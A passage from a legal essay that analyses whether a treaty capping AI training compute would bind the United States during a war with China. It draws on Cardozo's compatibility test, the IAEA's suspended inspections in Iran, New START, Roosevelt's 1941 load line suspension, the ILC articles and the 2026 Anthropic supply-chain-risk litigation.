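*Clark* shows that a court can sort the parts of one provision like this, but Douglas could rely on the Trading with the Enemy Act and the orders under it, which already separated payments to Germans from the ownership of land. A judge with no statute to follow would have to decide which uses of AI count as military, and might prefer to suspend the deployment limit for everyone who worked for the government.

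### Inspectors from the enemy and from elsewhere

A treaty right for Chinese inspectors to enter American data centers would fail Cardozo's test more clearly than the commuters' right to cross the border in *Karnuth*. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first. With that access, they would learn the layout, power supply and security of buildings that China's air force might want to destroy.

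Inspectors from neutral countries or an international agency would not work for the enemy. That answers part of the objection, but the government could still worry about leaks, and the agency would have to worry about its staff being killed. Both concerns have arisen in Iran's dealings with international inspectors since June 2025.

The United Nations' International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium from peaceful uses. It has inspected Iranian facilities under a safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, that has no special rules for wartime. Israel attacked several of those facilities between June 13 and 24, 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to its director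 general's report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

On July 2, 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, answered that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Iran argues that because its safeguards agreement does not mention war, the parties must have meant it for peacetime. The Department of Defense would make a similar argument about the training cap. In September 2025, Iran told the IAEA that the agreement "lacks provisions on implementation of safeguards measures under war conditions" (Rauf 2025, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). A spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization said the agreement was meant for "normal conditions, not wartime situations" (Iran Daily, *IAEA Safeguards Agreement fails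 to address post-war conditions*).

The text of the agreement weakens this argument. Article 68 requires Iran to report without delay if an "unusual incident or circumstances" may have led to a loss of nuclear material, and the bombing of a uranium store is certainly an unusual incident. An interview in Iran Daily includes a concession that the article obliges Iran to notify the agency. Iran has a better argument that nobody had worked out how to inspect a bombed facility. Rauf expects inspectors at such a site to face unexploded munitions and toxic uranium compounds.

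For a while the two sides compromised. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August 2025, partly because Russia, which supplies its fuel, insisted on it. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures covering every declared facility. By November 19 inspectors had visited many of the sites that the attacks had missed, Grossi told the agency's board (IAEA, 2025). On November 20 the board adopted a resolution requesting more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

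Iran then came closer to arguing that safeguards were incompatible with war. In February 2026 it told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable," and inconsistent with its essential security. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped a second time. Iran's *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), a paper it circulated in June, counted at least 17 waves of attacks on its nuclear facilities in less than ten months. The paper said events had proved that Iran's earlier fear of further strikes was not a pretext.

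The agency's board disagreed. On June 10, 2026, it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which stressed that Iran could not suspend or amend the safeguards agreement on its own.

The vote did not reopen the damaged sites. In August, Iran's nuclear chief said inspectors could not enter them without an approved protocol for wartime conditions (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In November, Iran refused even to discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening new attacks, but it promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling," and inspectors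 still had no access to the sites bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

No court has judged the dispute, and both sides have strong interests in it, but a judge could still draw on it. Bushehr suggests that war does not make international inspection impossible everywhere. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, and damage appeared about 350 meters from the reactor, yet inspectors worked there from June 1 to 3 and again in September. A government would be overstating its case if it said it could not admit neutral inspectors to any data center during a war. An American judge might uphold inspectors' access to a commercial cluster in Ohio but refuse it for one that ran military software.

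Iran also complained about confidentiality, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. The American government could raise the same worry about AI inspections. China could try to buy information from even a Swiss inspector, or hack the agency's computers. Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information even in peacetime. The judge would have to ask what the inspectors would see, because a count of the chips in a building reveals less than the contents of a training run.

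### Whether the cap can stand without inspection

If all inspection stops, the government will argue that the training cap must stop too. Cardozo accepted that a provision that is harmless on its own may still lapse if it belongs to an "inseparable scheme" with others that conflict with the war. But he also said that the loss of other provisions does not settle whether the rest survive. A whole treaty falls only if it is what the Institute's rules called an indivisible act, and a judge has to look at the purpose of the particular articles.

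The inheritance treaties were easy to divide. Techt could own land in New York whether or not American ships could trade in Austrian ports. In MIRI's draft, the training limits and their verification depend on each other much more. Scher and colleagues call verification a key part of the agreement and say that giving each side assurance about the other is one of its main aims. If the negotiators of the model treaty agreed, neither country would have accepted the cap without the inspectors.

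Governments sometimes accept limits that nobody inspects. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. The Biological Weapons Convention still lacks a verification system because several major powers blocked one in 2001. These cases show that a limit can function as a legal promise without inspectors. They are weaker evidence about a treaty that promised inspectors, because its parties lose part of what they bargained for when the inspectors leave, whereas states that sign an unverified ban know they are getting no inspections. Wan and colleagues also regard agreements without enforcement as fragile.

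New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, is a closer comparison. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He objected that Western governments wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them. But the Russian foreign ministry said the same day that Russia would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired.

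The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld some of its own data in response, but said it would respect the limits as long as Russia did. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Seven months later, Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since the treaty expired.

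For three years, two hostile governments publicly treated a cap as separate from the inspections that went with it. This proves that governments can choose to do so, though opponents of the training run would say it proves that a cap can outlast its inspections. Russia considered the whole treaty suspended and presented its restraint as its own decision, so its statement does not show that it felt legally bound. The American position helps the opponents more, because the United States considered Russia still bound by everything it had promised, including the limits. The two countries were also not formally at war, and the suspension came from a political announcement, not from any rule about the effect of war.

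The physical differences between warheads and training runs also favor the government. Satellites can monitor missile silos and submarine bases, and loading large numbers of extra warheads takes time, so American officials had some chance of noticing a large Russian buildup without inspectors, even though they could not count the warheads on each missile. A large chip cluster could pass the training cap within hours, and satellites could not detect that it was training. The AI treaty therefore depends more on inspection than New START did.

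Iran's uranium shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of material after an attack. Before the June 2025 attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to do so for well over a year. Satellite pictures showed vehicles moving near the tunnels where Iran had stored some of the material, but the agency could no longer say how much there was or where. Large chip clusters are harder to hide than uranium, which Rauf says could fit in as few as 16 small cylinders, but seeing what the chips are computing is harder than finding the clusters.

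Still, the loss of inspection in Iran has not ended Iran's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. That promise is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a separate safeguards agreement exists to verify it. Rauf reported in November 2025 that Iran and the agency both regarded Iran as still committed to the treaty. Members of the Iranian parliament were later debating whether to leave it, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). They would have had little need to debate this if the attacks had already ended the treaty. The example is less helpful to opponents of the training run because the model treaty does not put its inspection rules in a separate agreement.

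International lawyers would start from a presumption less favorable than Cardozo's to keeping part of a treaty in force. Under the International Law Commission's draft articles, if armed conflict suspends or ends a treaty, the suspension or termination normally applies to the whole treaty. The rest can continue only if the affected clauses can be applied separately from it, accepting those clauses was not an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and continuing without them would not be unjust.

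The training cap meets the practical condition, since a developer can count its own FLOP without an inspector. The main difficulty is consent, because the government could show from the negotiating record that senators had asked about inspection at every hearing and that the cap would have failed without it. Justice would depend on China's conduct. Continuing to obey the cap would be unfair to the United States if China had clearly broken it, but less obviously unfair if American intelligence agencies thought China was still complying.

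If neutral inspectors kept working in both countries, even at only some of the declared sites, the government could no longer say that the scheme had collapsed. If they worked only in the United States, the scheme would protect only China, and the argument for separating the cap would be weaker than with no inspectors at all.

The judge might also ask who was responsible for the inspectors' absence. Iran stresses that the agency withdrew its own staff in June 2025, while the agency says they have long been ready to return but Iran will not let them in. The American government would not be to blame if an international agency pulled its inspectors out of Virginia because missiles were landing there. But if the agency was willing to stay and the Department of Defense locked its inspectors out in the first week of the war, the government would be asking to escape the cap because nobody could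 verify it, when its own decision was part of the reason. A judge who thought the military need was weak could refuse to let the government benefit from that decision.

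## What the President and Congress decide before the judge does

Cardozo wrote that judges should use his compatibility test while a war continues with "the will of the political departments of the government unrevealed," and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted and adopted this passage in *Clark v. Allen*. If the President or Congress has already decided what happens to the training cap during the war, an American judge will normally follow that decision, even if the cap would have passed the test.

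### What settles the question

Cardozo named three acts that end the judge's role. The President and Senate can denounce a treaty, formally announcing that the country is leaving it. Congress can pass a law that conflicts with it. A peace treaty can replace it, either expressly or by implication. Justice Douglas described the first two more broadly in *Clark*. He thought a court should not enforce a provision if the President or Congress had formulated a national policy "quite inconsistent" with enforcing it. His wording also seems to cover a proclamation that suspends a treaty without ending it.

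The table shows how these acts apply to the 5 × 10^24 FLOP run that the Department of Defense wants in the second month of the war.

| Act | Effect in an American court | Effect on the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Denunciation | Ends the treaty when any notice period expires | With twelve months' notice, the cap still applies |
| Conflicting statute | Overrides the treaty at once | Permitted, if the statute clearly authorizes it |
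| Presidential proclamation | Probably suspends the treaty, but cannot repeal a statute | Permitted, unless a separate statute forbids it |
| Peace treaty | May end, revive or replace the earlier treaty | None, because it comes too late |

A notice of withdrawal that has not yet taken effect is the hardest case to classify. The government could argue that the notice already shows national policy. Its opponents could answer that the treaty keeps the cap in force until the notice period ends, and that a President who wanted a faster exit could have asked Congress for one. The opponents' argument seems stronger, because otherwise a notice period would have no effect in a war.

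A statute overrides a treaty only if the two conflict fairly clearly. In *Clark*, the California relatives argued that the Trading with the Enemy Act was inconsistent with any right of Germans to inherit, because it let the government take over property they inherited. Douglas replied that the government could use the same power against citizens of friendly countries, including Britain and Norway, whose treaties had similar inheritance clauses. He would "not readily assume" that Congress had meant to cancel all of them. The government also did not have to take the property, and if it did, an heir might still benefit because the money could go toward debts the heir owed to Americans.

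Congress could override the training cap by passing an act that authorized training "without regard to any treaty limit", which would leave the judge nothing to decide. An act that only gave the Department of Defense $10 billion for "advanced AI" would probably not override the cap, because the Department could spend the money on models below 10^24 FLOP.

The relatives also pointed out that Prussia and the United States had agreed on a nearly identical inheritance clause in 1828. They inferred that this clause had not survived the First World War, because Germany and the United States negotiated another in 1923. Douglas found the history inconclusive. Governments may restate an old promise to remove doubt about it, so a new AI agreement after a war would not prove that the old training cap had lapsed.

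Their last argument was that Germany had ceased to exist as an independent country when it surrendered. Douglas considered whether a country could still perform its treaties to be essentially a political question, so he looked at what the governments had done. The Allied Control Council, which ran occupied Germany, had taken charge of the country's treaty obligations, and nobody in Washington had treated those obligations as over.

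The government's conduct can support a treaty as well as undermine it. Suppose the President announced in the first week of the war that the United States would stay below 10^24 FLOP for as long as China did. The Department would then have trouble persuading a judge that obeying the cap conflicted with national policy, at least until the President changed course or China broke the limit.

### The State Department's change of view

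An opinion from a government department carries less authority than any of these acts. In 1918 Secretary of State Robert Lansing thought that treaty provisions on inheritance were not in force during the war with Germany and Austria, but Cardozo enforced the Austrian provision two years later. By 1945 the State Department had apparently changed its view. On May 21, Acting Secretary Joseph Grew wrote to the Attorney General about the government's position in the California case, where it was relying on the Germans' right to inherit.

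Douglas mentioned both opinions but relied on neither. He wrote that the Department's attitude had "varied," and that attitudes and conduct under earlier treaties depended on too many circumstances to be a "sure guide" to the 1923 treaty. He then compared the inheritance clause with wartime policy himself. His conclusion about land agreed with the Department's newer view, so *Clark* does not show what he would have done if he had disagreed with the Department.

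The Supreme Court has since said, in *Medellín* and other cases, that the executive branch's reading of a treaty deserves "great weight." A letter from today's State Department would therefore help the government more than Lansing's opinion might suggest. Its value would depend partly on when the Department formed its view. If officials had told the Senate in peacetime that the training cap would continue during a war, then told the judge the opposite once the Department of Defense wanted a larger model, the government's opponents could fairly say the new view was prepared for the lawsuit.

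### Overloaded ships in 1941

The closest precedent for suspending a technical safety limit concerns merchant ships. A load line is a mark on the hull that shows how low a ship may safely sit in the water. Under the International Load Lines Convention of 1930, no ship it covered could sail abroad until it had been surveyed and carried the required marks, according to the text in the Philippine Judiciary E-Library. The model treaty also combines a numerical limit with a check before use, but it applies the limit to training and the check to deployment.

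In the spring of 1941, while the United States was still neutral, its government began diverting oil tankers to help Britain's war effort. The tankers carried oil from the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico to ports farther up the Atlantic coast, where other ships collected it for Britain. Filling a tanker past its load line could increase the oil it carried on each trip without requiring new ships.

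American diplomats started discussing the convention in June. The Office of the Historian's *Suspension of the Load Line Convention for the duration of the emergency* lists a memorandum dated June 26, followed by telegrams to and from London and one to Havana. Francis Biddle, the Acting Attorney General, gave his legal opinion on July 28. On August 9, four months before the United States entered the war, President Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed that the convention would not bind the country "for the duration of the present emergency."

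Biddle relied on *rebus sic stantibus*, a doctrine under which a treaty may stop binding a country when the basic conditions behind it have changed. He told Roosevelt that a country harmed by such a change had an "unquestioned right" to suspend the treaty. The following year, Herbert Briggs, an American scholar of international law, reviewed the authorities Biddle cited in the notes to *The Attorney General Invokes Rebus Sic Stantibus* (Briggs, 1942) and found that several did not support him.

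Biddle had quoted Sir John Fischer Williams, an English lawyer, but left out Williams's conclusion that a country could not apply the doctrine on its own and needed either the agreement of everyone affected or a tribunal's decision. Biddle also cited the sixth edition of a standard treatise, which Briggs could not consult because it was not out yet. The fifth edition did not support the point, and Briggs wrote that such citations would "trap only those who fail to check them."

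Briggs also objected that writers on the doctrine usually treated it as a ground for ending a treaty, whereas Roosevelt had suspended one. The State Department said that eight Latin American parties had agreed to the suspension, but Briggs replied that this did not show compliance with Article 20 of the convention, and neither Roosevelt nor Biddle had claimed that it did. He also doubted that the convention was the obstacle. It applied only to international voyages, so it did not cover a tanker sailing from Texas to New Jersey, and officials had already relaxed the separate American rules for coastal shipping.

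None of these objections reversed the suspension. It lasted until after the war, when President Harry Truman revoked Roosevelt's proclamation, saying the suspension was "no longer necessary or desirable." Truman's own proclamation made the convention apply to the United States again.

Diplomats later wrote a suspension procedure into another maritime agreement, the convention that replaced a 1929 treaty on safety at sea. Under the text in the National Library of New Zealand, a government that suspends its obligations must give notice immediately, and other countries keep their powers over its ships in their ports. The model treaty has no such procedure, so a President who wanted to suspend it would have to argue from general law, as Biddle did.

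### A proclamation suspending the training cap

A President's lawyers could adapt Biddle's argument fairly easily. They would say that the United States accepted the training cap on the assumption that it was at peace with China and could inspect Chinese data centers, and that the war had removed both conditions.

This argument would be weak under international law, since the United States could hardly claim that it had not foreseen a war with China. The scholar Chesney Hill, whose 1934 study Briggs quoted, thought that a change of circumstances mattered only in relation to what the parties had wanted when they made the treaty. On his view, a judge who had already concluded that the parties meant the cap to continue in wartime could not then use the war as a reason to hold that the cap no longer applied.

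But an American judge might never examine the argument. Douglas did not say in *Clark* that a President's wartime policy had to be correct under international law for a court to follow it. If the President proclaimed that the cap no longer bound the United States, a suit that relied only on the treaty would probably fail, even if the proclamation's reasoning was as poor as Biddle's. China and the other parties could still accuse the United States of breaking the treaty.

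The challengers' best reply would be that Cardozo described denunciation as an act of the President and Senate together. But Roosevelt suspended the load line convention by himself, and *Goldwater* left presidents free in practice to end treaties without the Senate. A judge unwilling to stop a president from ending a treaty in peacetime would be unlikely to stop one from suspending it during a war with another party to the treaty.

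A statute would constrain the president much more than the treaty alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), decided during the Korean War, the Supreme Court held that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. By the same reasoning, if Congress had made training a crime, the president could not lift that ban by suspending the treaty, unless Congress had tied the ban to the treaty.

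Congress would have considerable control over the outcome if it wrote the statute before the war. It could authorize the President to lift the ban for a particular military training run, require a report on the danger first, or allow no exception without a new vote. A judge would then interpret those terms, which is much more familiar work than deciding how war affects a treaty.

The shipping precedent also involved a more limited danger, since an overloaded tanker mainly endangered its own crew and cargo, and only until it was unloaded. The parties to the AI treaty may have adopted the cap because they feared that a single model could harm people everywhere. Biddle had no such risk to weigh against the need for oil, so Congress or a careful President should want more evidence before suspending the cap than Roosevelt needed before letting ships carry heavier loads.

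### Military AI in American courts in 2026

Two federal courts recently weighed the American military's demands for AI against a supplier's objections. The disputes concerned government purchasing and free speech and involved no treaty, but they give some idea of how judges might respond to a suit against a military training run.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

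On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, the Department would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and by early March the Department had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington.

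The California court issued an early order in March. In April the appeals court reached a conflicting result on an emergency request to pause the designation before it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Three D.C. Circuit judges denied that request on April 8 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, and said that the case raised "novel and difficult questions." Anthropic might lose a good deal of money that it could never recover, which the judges called a "relatively contained risk" to one company. They weighed that against the prospect of judges managing how the Department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict." The United States had begun a new round of strikes on Iran less than six weeks earlier.

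A rival developer that asked for an emergency order against the training run would face the same comparison. Its injury would be a lost contract, a kind of harm that counted for little in April. Once the developer was properly in court, though, a judge could also consider the danger of an uncontrollable model as part of the public interest. The judge would then have to weigh that danger against the government's view of what the public interest required in a war.

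The Department's case did less well in California, where the court had the full administrative record. On August 27 the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth's designation violated the statute he relied on. The court accepted that it owed the government deference on national security, but it also checked the government's explanation against its conduct. Hegseth had suggested treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. The Department then kept negotiating a contract and told the company they were "very close." The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery.

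A judge could test the Department's case for a training run in the same way. If officials swore they needed a model above the cap within weeks, the judge could ask why they had left a suitable cluster idle for a month, or why they had never tried training a model just below 10^24 FLOP. A judge doesn't need to know more about warfare than a general to ask these questions. But the California court said the Department was free to choose its own AI supplier, and objected only to the much broader penalties the Department had imposed. The ruling did not require the military to use or give up any particular model.

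Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Within a week, the government had told the appeals court in Washington that the California decision did not help Anthropic there because the two designations were "distinct agency actions," according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

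On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation before it. The designation rests on a 2018 statute that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information technology product or "otherwise manipulate" it so that it fails to work as intended. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the statute could cover a company that openly built restrictions into its product. He noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over an operation abroad had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

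Anthropic replied that it could not switch off a model it had already delivered. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the Department would need new versions, which Anthropic would train, and could not rely on systems "trapped in amber." The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the other statute, which defined the risk more narrowly. On free speech, it concluded that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, regardless of the company's views on AI regulation.

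Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the statute covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings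 that favored the executive branch. The majority's opinion therefore may not settle even the law on government purchasing.

These rulings show that judges will sometimes decide a dispute about military AI during a war, since both courts eventually ruled on whether the Department had acted lawfully. But Congress had passed statutes that limited what the Department could do, and the 2018 law sent challenges to the D.C. Circuit. Someone suing under the AI treaty would be in a much weaker position unless Congress had provided a similar route.

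The treaty's defenders would have a better case than Anthropic in one respect. Hegseth objected to letting a private supplier have "veto power" over the military. The President would have negotiated the training cap and the Senate would have approved it, so a judge who enforced it would be holding the government to its own decision. But the defenders would be asking the court to stop the Department from having a more capable model, which Anthropic never did. A court that hesitated to make the military keep an unwanted supplier would probably hesitate much more to deny it a model it wanted.

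### How likely the government is to stay silent

Cardozo could apply his test because neither the President nor Congress had decided whether Sara Techt should inherit part of a house in New York. Officials would pay far more attention to a treaty that capped military AI models at 10^24 FLOP. The armed forces confirmed that they were using AI against Iran, according to Fox News. Hegseth had already shown concern about suppliers' terms of service when he ordered in January 2026 that the Department's AI contracts must permit any lawful use.

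The President would also have time to act. In 1941, 44 days passed between the first memorandum listed on the load line convention and Roosevelt's proclamation, though the country was not yet at war. At that pace, a President starting work the day war broke out could suspend the training cap midway through the second month. Lawyers could prepare a proclamation beforehand and shorten the delay to a few hours.

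Even so, a President might have good reasons to say nothing. A proclamation would alert China that the United States was about to train larger models and give it an excuse to do the same. If American intelligence agencies believed that China was still observing the cap, the President might prefer to leave it formally in place and hope that nobody discovered one secret run. A training run inside a military data center would be harder to observe than a ship's load line, which is visible from the dock.

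Secrecy would create a problem that neither *Techt* nor *Clark* addressed. If the President had signed a classified order suspending the cap for the Department of Defense, government lawyers could show it to the judge in private and argue that it settled national policy. The challengers could reply that Cardozo meant a decision the political branches had made public, and that a government should not keep the benefits of a public promise while secretly releasing itself from it. A judge might well accept the government's argument anyway, because the order would leave no doubt about what the President had decided.

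A contract for the run would be weaker evidence of national policy. If an official's signature on a purchase order were enough to suspend a treaty, the government could free itself from any limit by breaking it. The judge could reasonably ask for a decision by the President or someone the President had authorized to make it. The Justice Department would probably obtain one once it had to defend the run in court, so the lawsuit itself might end the political silence that allowed the judge to use Cardozo's test.

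The President and Congress are more likely to remain silent where the war gives them little reason to intervene. A President might suspend the cap for military training runs but say nothing about a company training a model to write advertisements or a retailer deploying a chatbot that has not passed its safety evaluation. Judges would then apply Cardozo's test mostly to commercial training and civilian deployment.

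## Treaties with neutral parties and wars without a declaration

Cardozo devised his compatibility test for a bilateral treaty and a war that Congress had declared. The missionary society, the commuters, the heirs and the two fugitives from Italy also relied on bilateral treaties, and each case followed a declared war with the other country. The model treaty also has neutral parties, and the United States might fight China without declaring war. Both differences give the training cap's defenders arguments that nobody could have made in the older cases.

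### What the United States would still owe neutral parties

When the United States and Italy went to war in 1941, no third country had a stake in their extradition treaty. But if the United States and China went to war, Switzerland, Brazil and any other neutral parties to the model treaty would still be at peace with both.

After the Second World War, American and British officials considered how war affects multilateral treaties that include neutral parties. The International Law Commission quotes a January 1948 letter about non-political multilateral treaties from Ernest Gross, the State Department's legal adviser. Gross wrote that the war had ended or suspended their execution only "as between opposing belligerents." Unless there were special reasons to think otherwise, he thought they had stayed in force between a country at war and the neutral parties. The British Foreign Office had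 written three weeks earlier that war should not by itself end a multilateral convention, especially one with neutral parties, and had given postal conventions as an example.

A country can suspend a postal convention toward its enemy and still honor it toward neutral parties, because it can refuse the enemy's mail while delivering mail to Switzerland. A training cap cannot be divided this way, because a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the cap owed to every party. If the United States still owes the cap to Switzerland, suspending it toward China would not free the Department of Defense to carry out the run.

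If the treaty has 40 parties, they form 780 pairs, and one could treat each pair as having exchanged its own promises to stay below the cap. A war between the United States and China would disrupt only the promises between those two countries. Each would still owe it to the other 38 parties to stay below the cap, so each would still benefit from its enemy's restraint even though neither owed the other anything under the treaty.

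The government would reply that the cap is a single arrangement rather than 39 separate bargains, and that the United States accepted it because China did, not to restrain countries like Luxembourg. It would argue that the cap works only if every major AI power observes it, so releasing one belligerent undoes it for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty gives this argument some support, because one party's wartime suspension could eventually free the others too.

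But the naval treaty released the other parties only after one of them had suspended its limits. While China stays below 10^24 FLOP, the United States still gets most of what it bargained for. If China exceeded the cap, the United States could cite that breach, which can justify suspending a treaty with or without a war. The AI treaty is therefore easier to read as a set of separate promises while China complies, and as a single arrangement once it stops.

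The letters of 1948 are also weaker support than they appear, because both concerned technical or non-political treaties, and a limit on rival powers' AI is plainly political. The Hague Conventions on the conduct of war remained in force during the First World War, and several neutral countries were parties to them, but Lord McNair thought they more likely survived because they laid down rules for wartime. Having neutral parties may therefore not be enough to preserve a treaty that does not regulate the conduct of war.

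A neutral government could protest to Washington, but it would have as much trouble as anyone else getting an American court to enforce a treaty that is not self-executing. Its rights could still decide a criminal case. Suppose Congress had banned training runs above a cap only "while the treaty is in force for the United States," and a developer exceeded the cap for commercial customers. Gross wrote that the treaties he was discussing were "still in force in respect of the United States" despite the war. A prosecutor could say nearly the same about the AI treaty, and the developer would have to show that a war with China had also ended American obligations to Switzerland under it.

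### Wars that nobody declares

Congress last declared war in 1942. The United States has since fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without a declaration, and a war with China might well begin with missile strikes before Congress votes.

In the older cases, a declaration gave judges a date for the start of the war. Cardozo, for example, could easily tell that Sara Techt had no vested right when the war began. Without a declaration, lawyers could spend weeks disputing whether and when a series of clashes at sea had become a war. The Department's training run would take only about 35 hours, so it could finish before the dispute was settled.

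The run's opponents could argue that cases such as *Karnuth* apply only to a formal state of war, and that fighting short of that leaves every treaty in force. Besides setting the date a war begins, a declaration activates wartime statutes, and Justice Douglas relied on one of them, the Trading with the Enemy Act, to work out national policy in *Clark*. Without a declaration, a judge might have less evidence of what Congress wanted.

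Still, most judges would probably give more weight to actual fighting than to whether war had been declared. Cardozo asked whether enforcing a provision would endanger the nation's safety, and that danger doesn't depend on a declaration. The D.C. Circuit likewise gave weight to the ongoing fighting, not to a formal state of war, when it refused Anthropic's emergency request.

International lawyers largely no longer require a declaration of war. Brownlie (2005), in *First report on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, began the International Law Commission's work on the subject with a definition of armed conflict that applied "regardless of a formal declaration of war." The Commission's final definition covers any "resort to armed force between States." Its commentary adds that a blockade can qualify even without fighting, so the Commission's rules would apply if the American navy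 blockaded Chinese ports to keep out advanced chips.

A single strike on a data center could also meet this definition. Brownlie's version covered only operations likely to affect treaties, but the Commission dropped that condition and made the scale and length of the fighting relevant at a later stage of the analysis. One strike could therefore make the rules apply without necessarily giving either country grounds to suspend a treaty.

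### The legal weight of the Commission's articles

The Vienna Convention does not cover the effects of war on treaties. Brownlie explains that the Commission decided in 1963 to leave them out of its draft because covering them would have required it to consider when the United Nations Charter allows countries to use force. The Commission returned to the subject in 2004 and adopted 18 articles and an annex in 2011.

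These articles are not a treaty, and no government has committed to following them. Lucius Caflisch, who succeeded Brownlie as the Commission's special rapporteur, recounts in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* that the United Nations General Assembly took note of them in December 2011. The Assembly put off deciding what form they should take until 2014, and then until 2017.

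An American judge could treat the articles as evidence of international law but would have to follow the Supreme Court if the two conflicted. The evidence is also partly circular, because the Commission drew heavily on American practice and cases. The Commission itself warned that national courts are a "problematical source" because they may depend on guidance from their own governments.

### Whether the training cap continues

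The Commission arranged its main articles in order of priority, so a judge who used them would take them in turn.

Under Article 3, armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, but this helps the training run's opponents less than it might seem. The Commission considered stating a presumption that treaties continue, and decided against it because existing law might not support one. Article 3 therefore prevents the Department of Defense from winning merely by proving that a war exists, but both sides must still argue about the cap itself.

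Article 4 gives effect to any terms the treaty contains about armed conflict. The model treaty has none, so the judge would move on to Article 5, which applies the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation. The Commission left the parties' intention out of this article, partly because negotiators rarely record what they want to happen in a war, but it acknowledged that the ordinary rules involve looking for intention anyway. The judge would therefore examine the same wording, purpose and negotiating record as an American court applying the intention test, and those favor the cap only slightly.

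If interpretation does not settle the matter, the relevant factors under Article 6 are the nature of the treaty, including its number of parties, and the nature of the conflict. The Commission thought that countries outside the fighting should suffer as little disruption as possible, which favors the cap if the treaty has many neutral parties. The scale, intensity and length of the war could weigh against the cap. During a ten-day exchange of missiles, the Department could hardly claim to need a model it had not started to train, but that claim would be much more believable in the third year of a war across the Pacific.

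Article 7 refers to a list of twelve categories of treaties whose subject matter implies that they continue, at least in part, during armed conflict. Arms limitation is not one of the categories. The list includes human rights treaties and treaties on rivers or embassies, but these have little in common with a training cap. The table shows the categories most similar to a cap.

| Category on the list | Why the training cap might belong | Why it might not |
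|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | It applies to armed forces | It limits what they build, not how they fight |
| Permanent regimes | It has no end date | Governments may lift it once the danger has passed |
| Multilateral law-making treaties | It sets a rule for the future conduct of many countries | The official letters of 1948 cover only non-political treaties |
| Protection of the environment | It guards against harm that could cross borders | It does not protect the natural environment |
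| Founding treaties of international organizations | MIRI's draft would create an organization | The model treaty does not |

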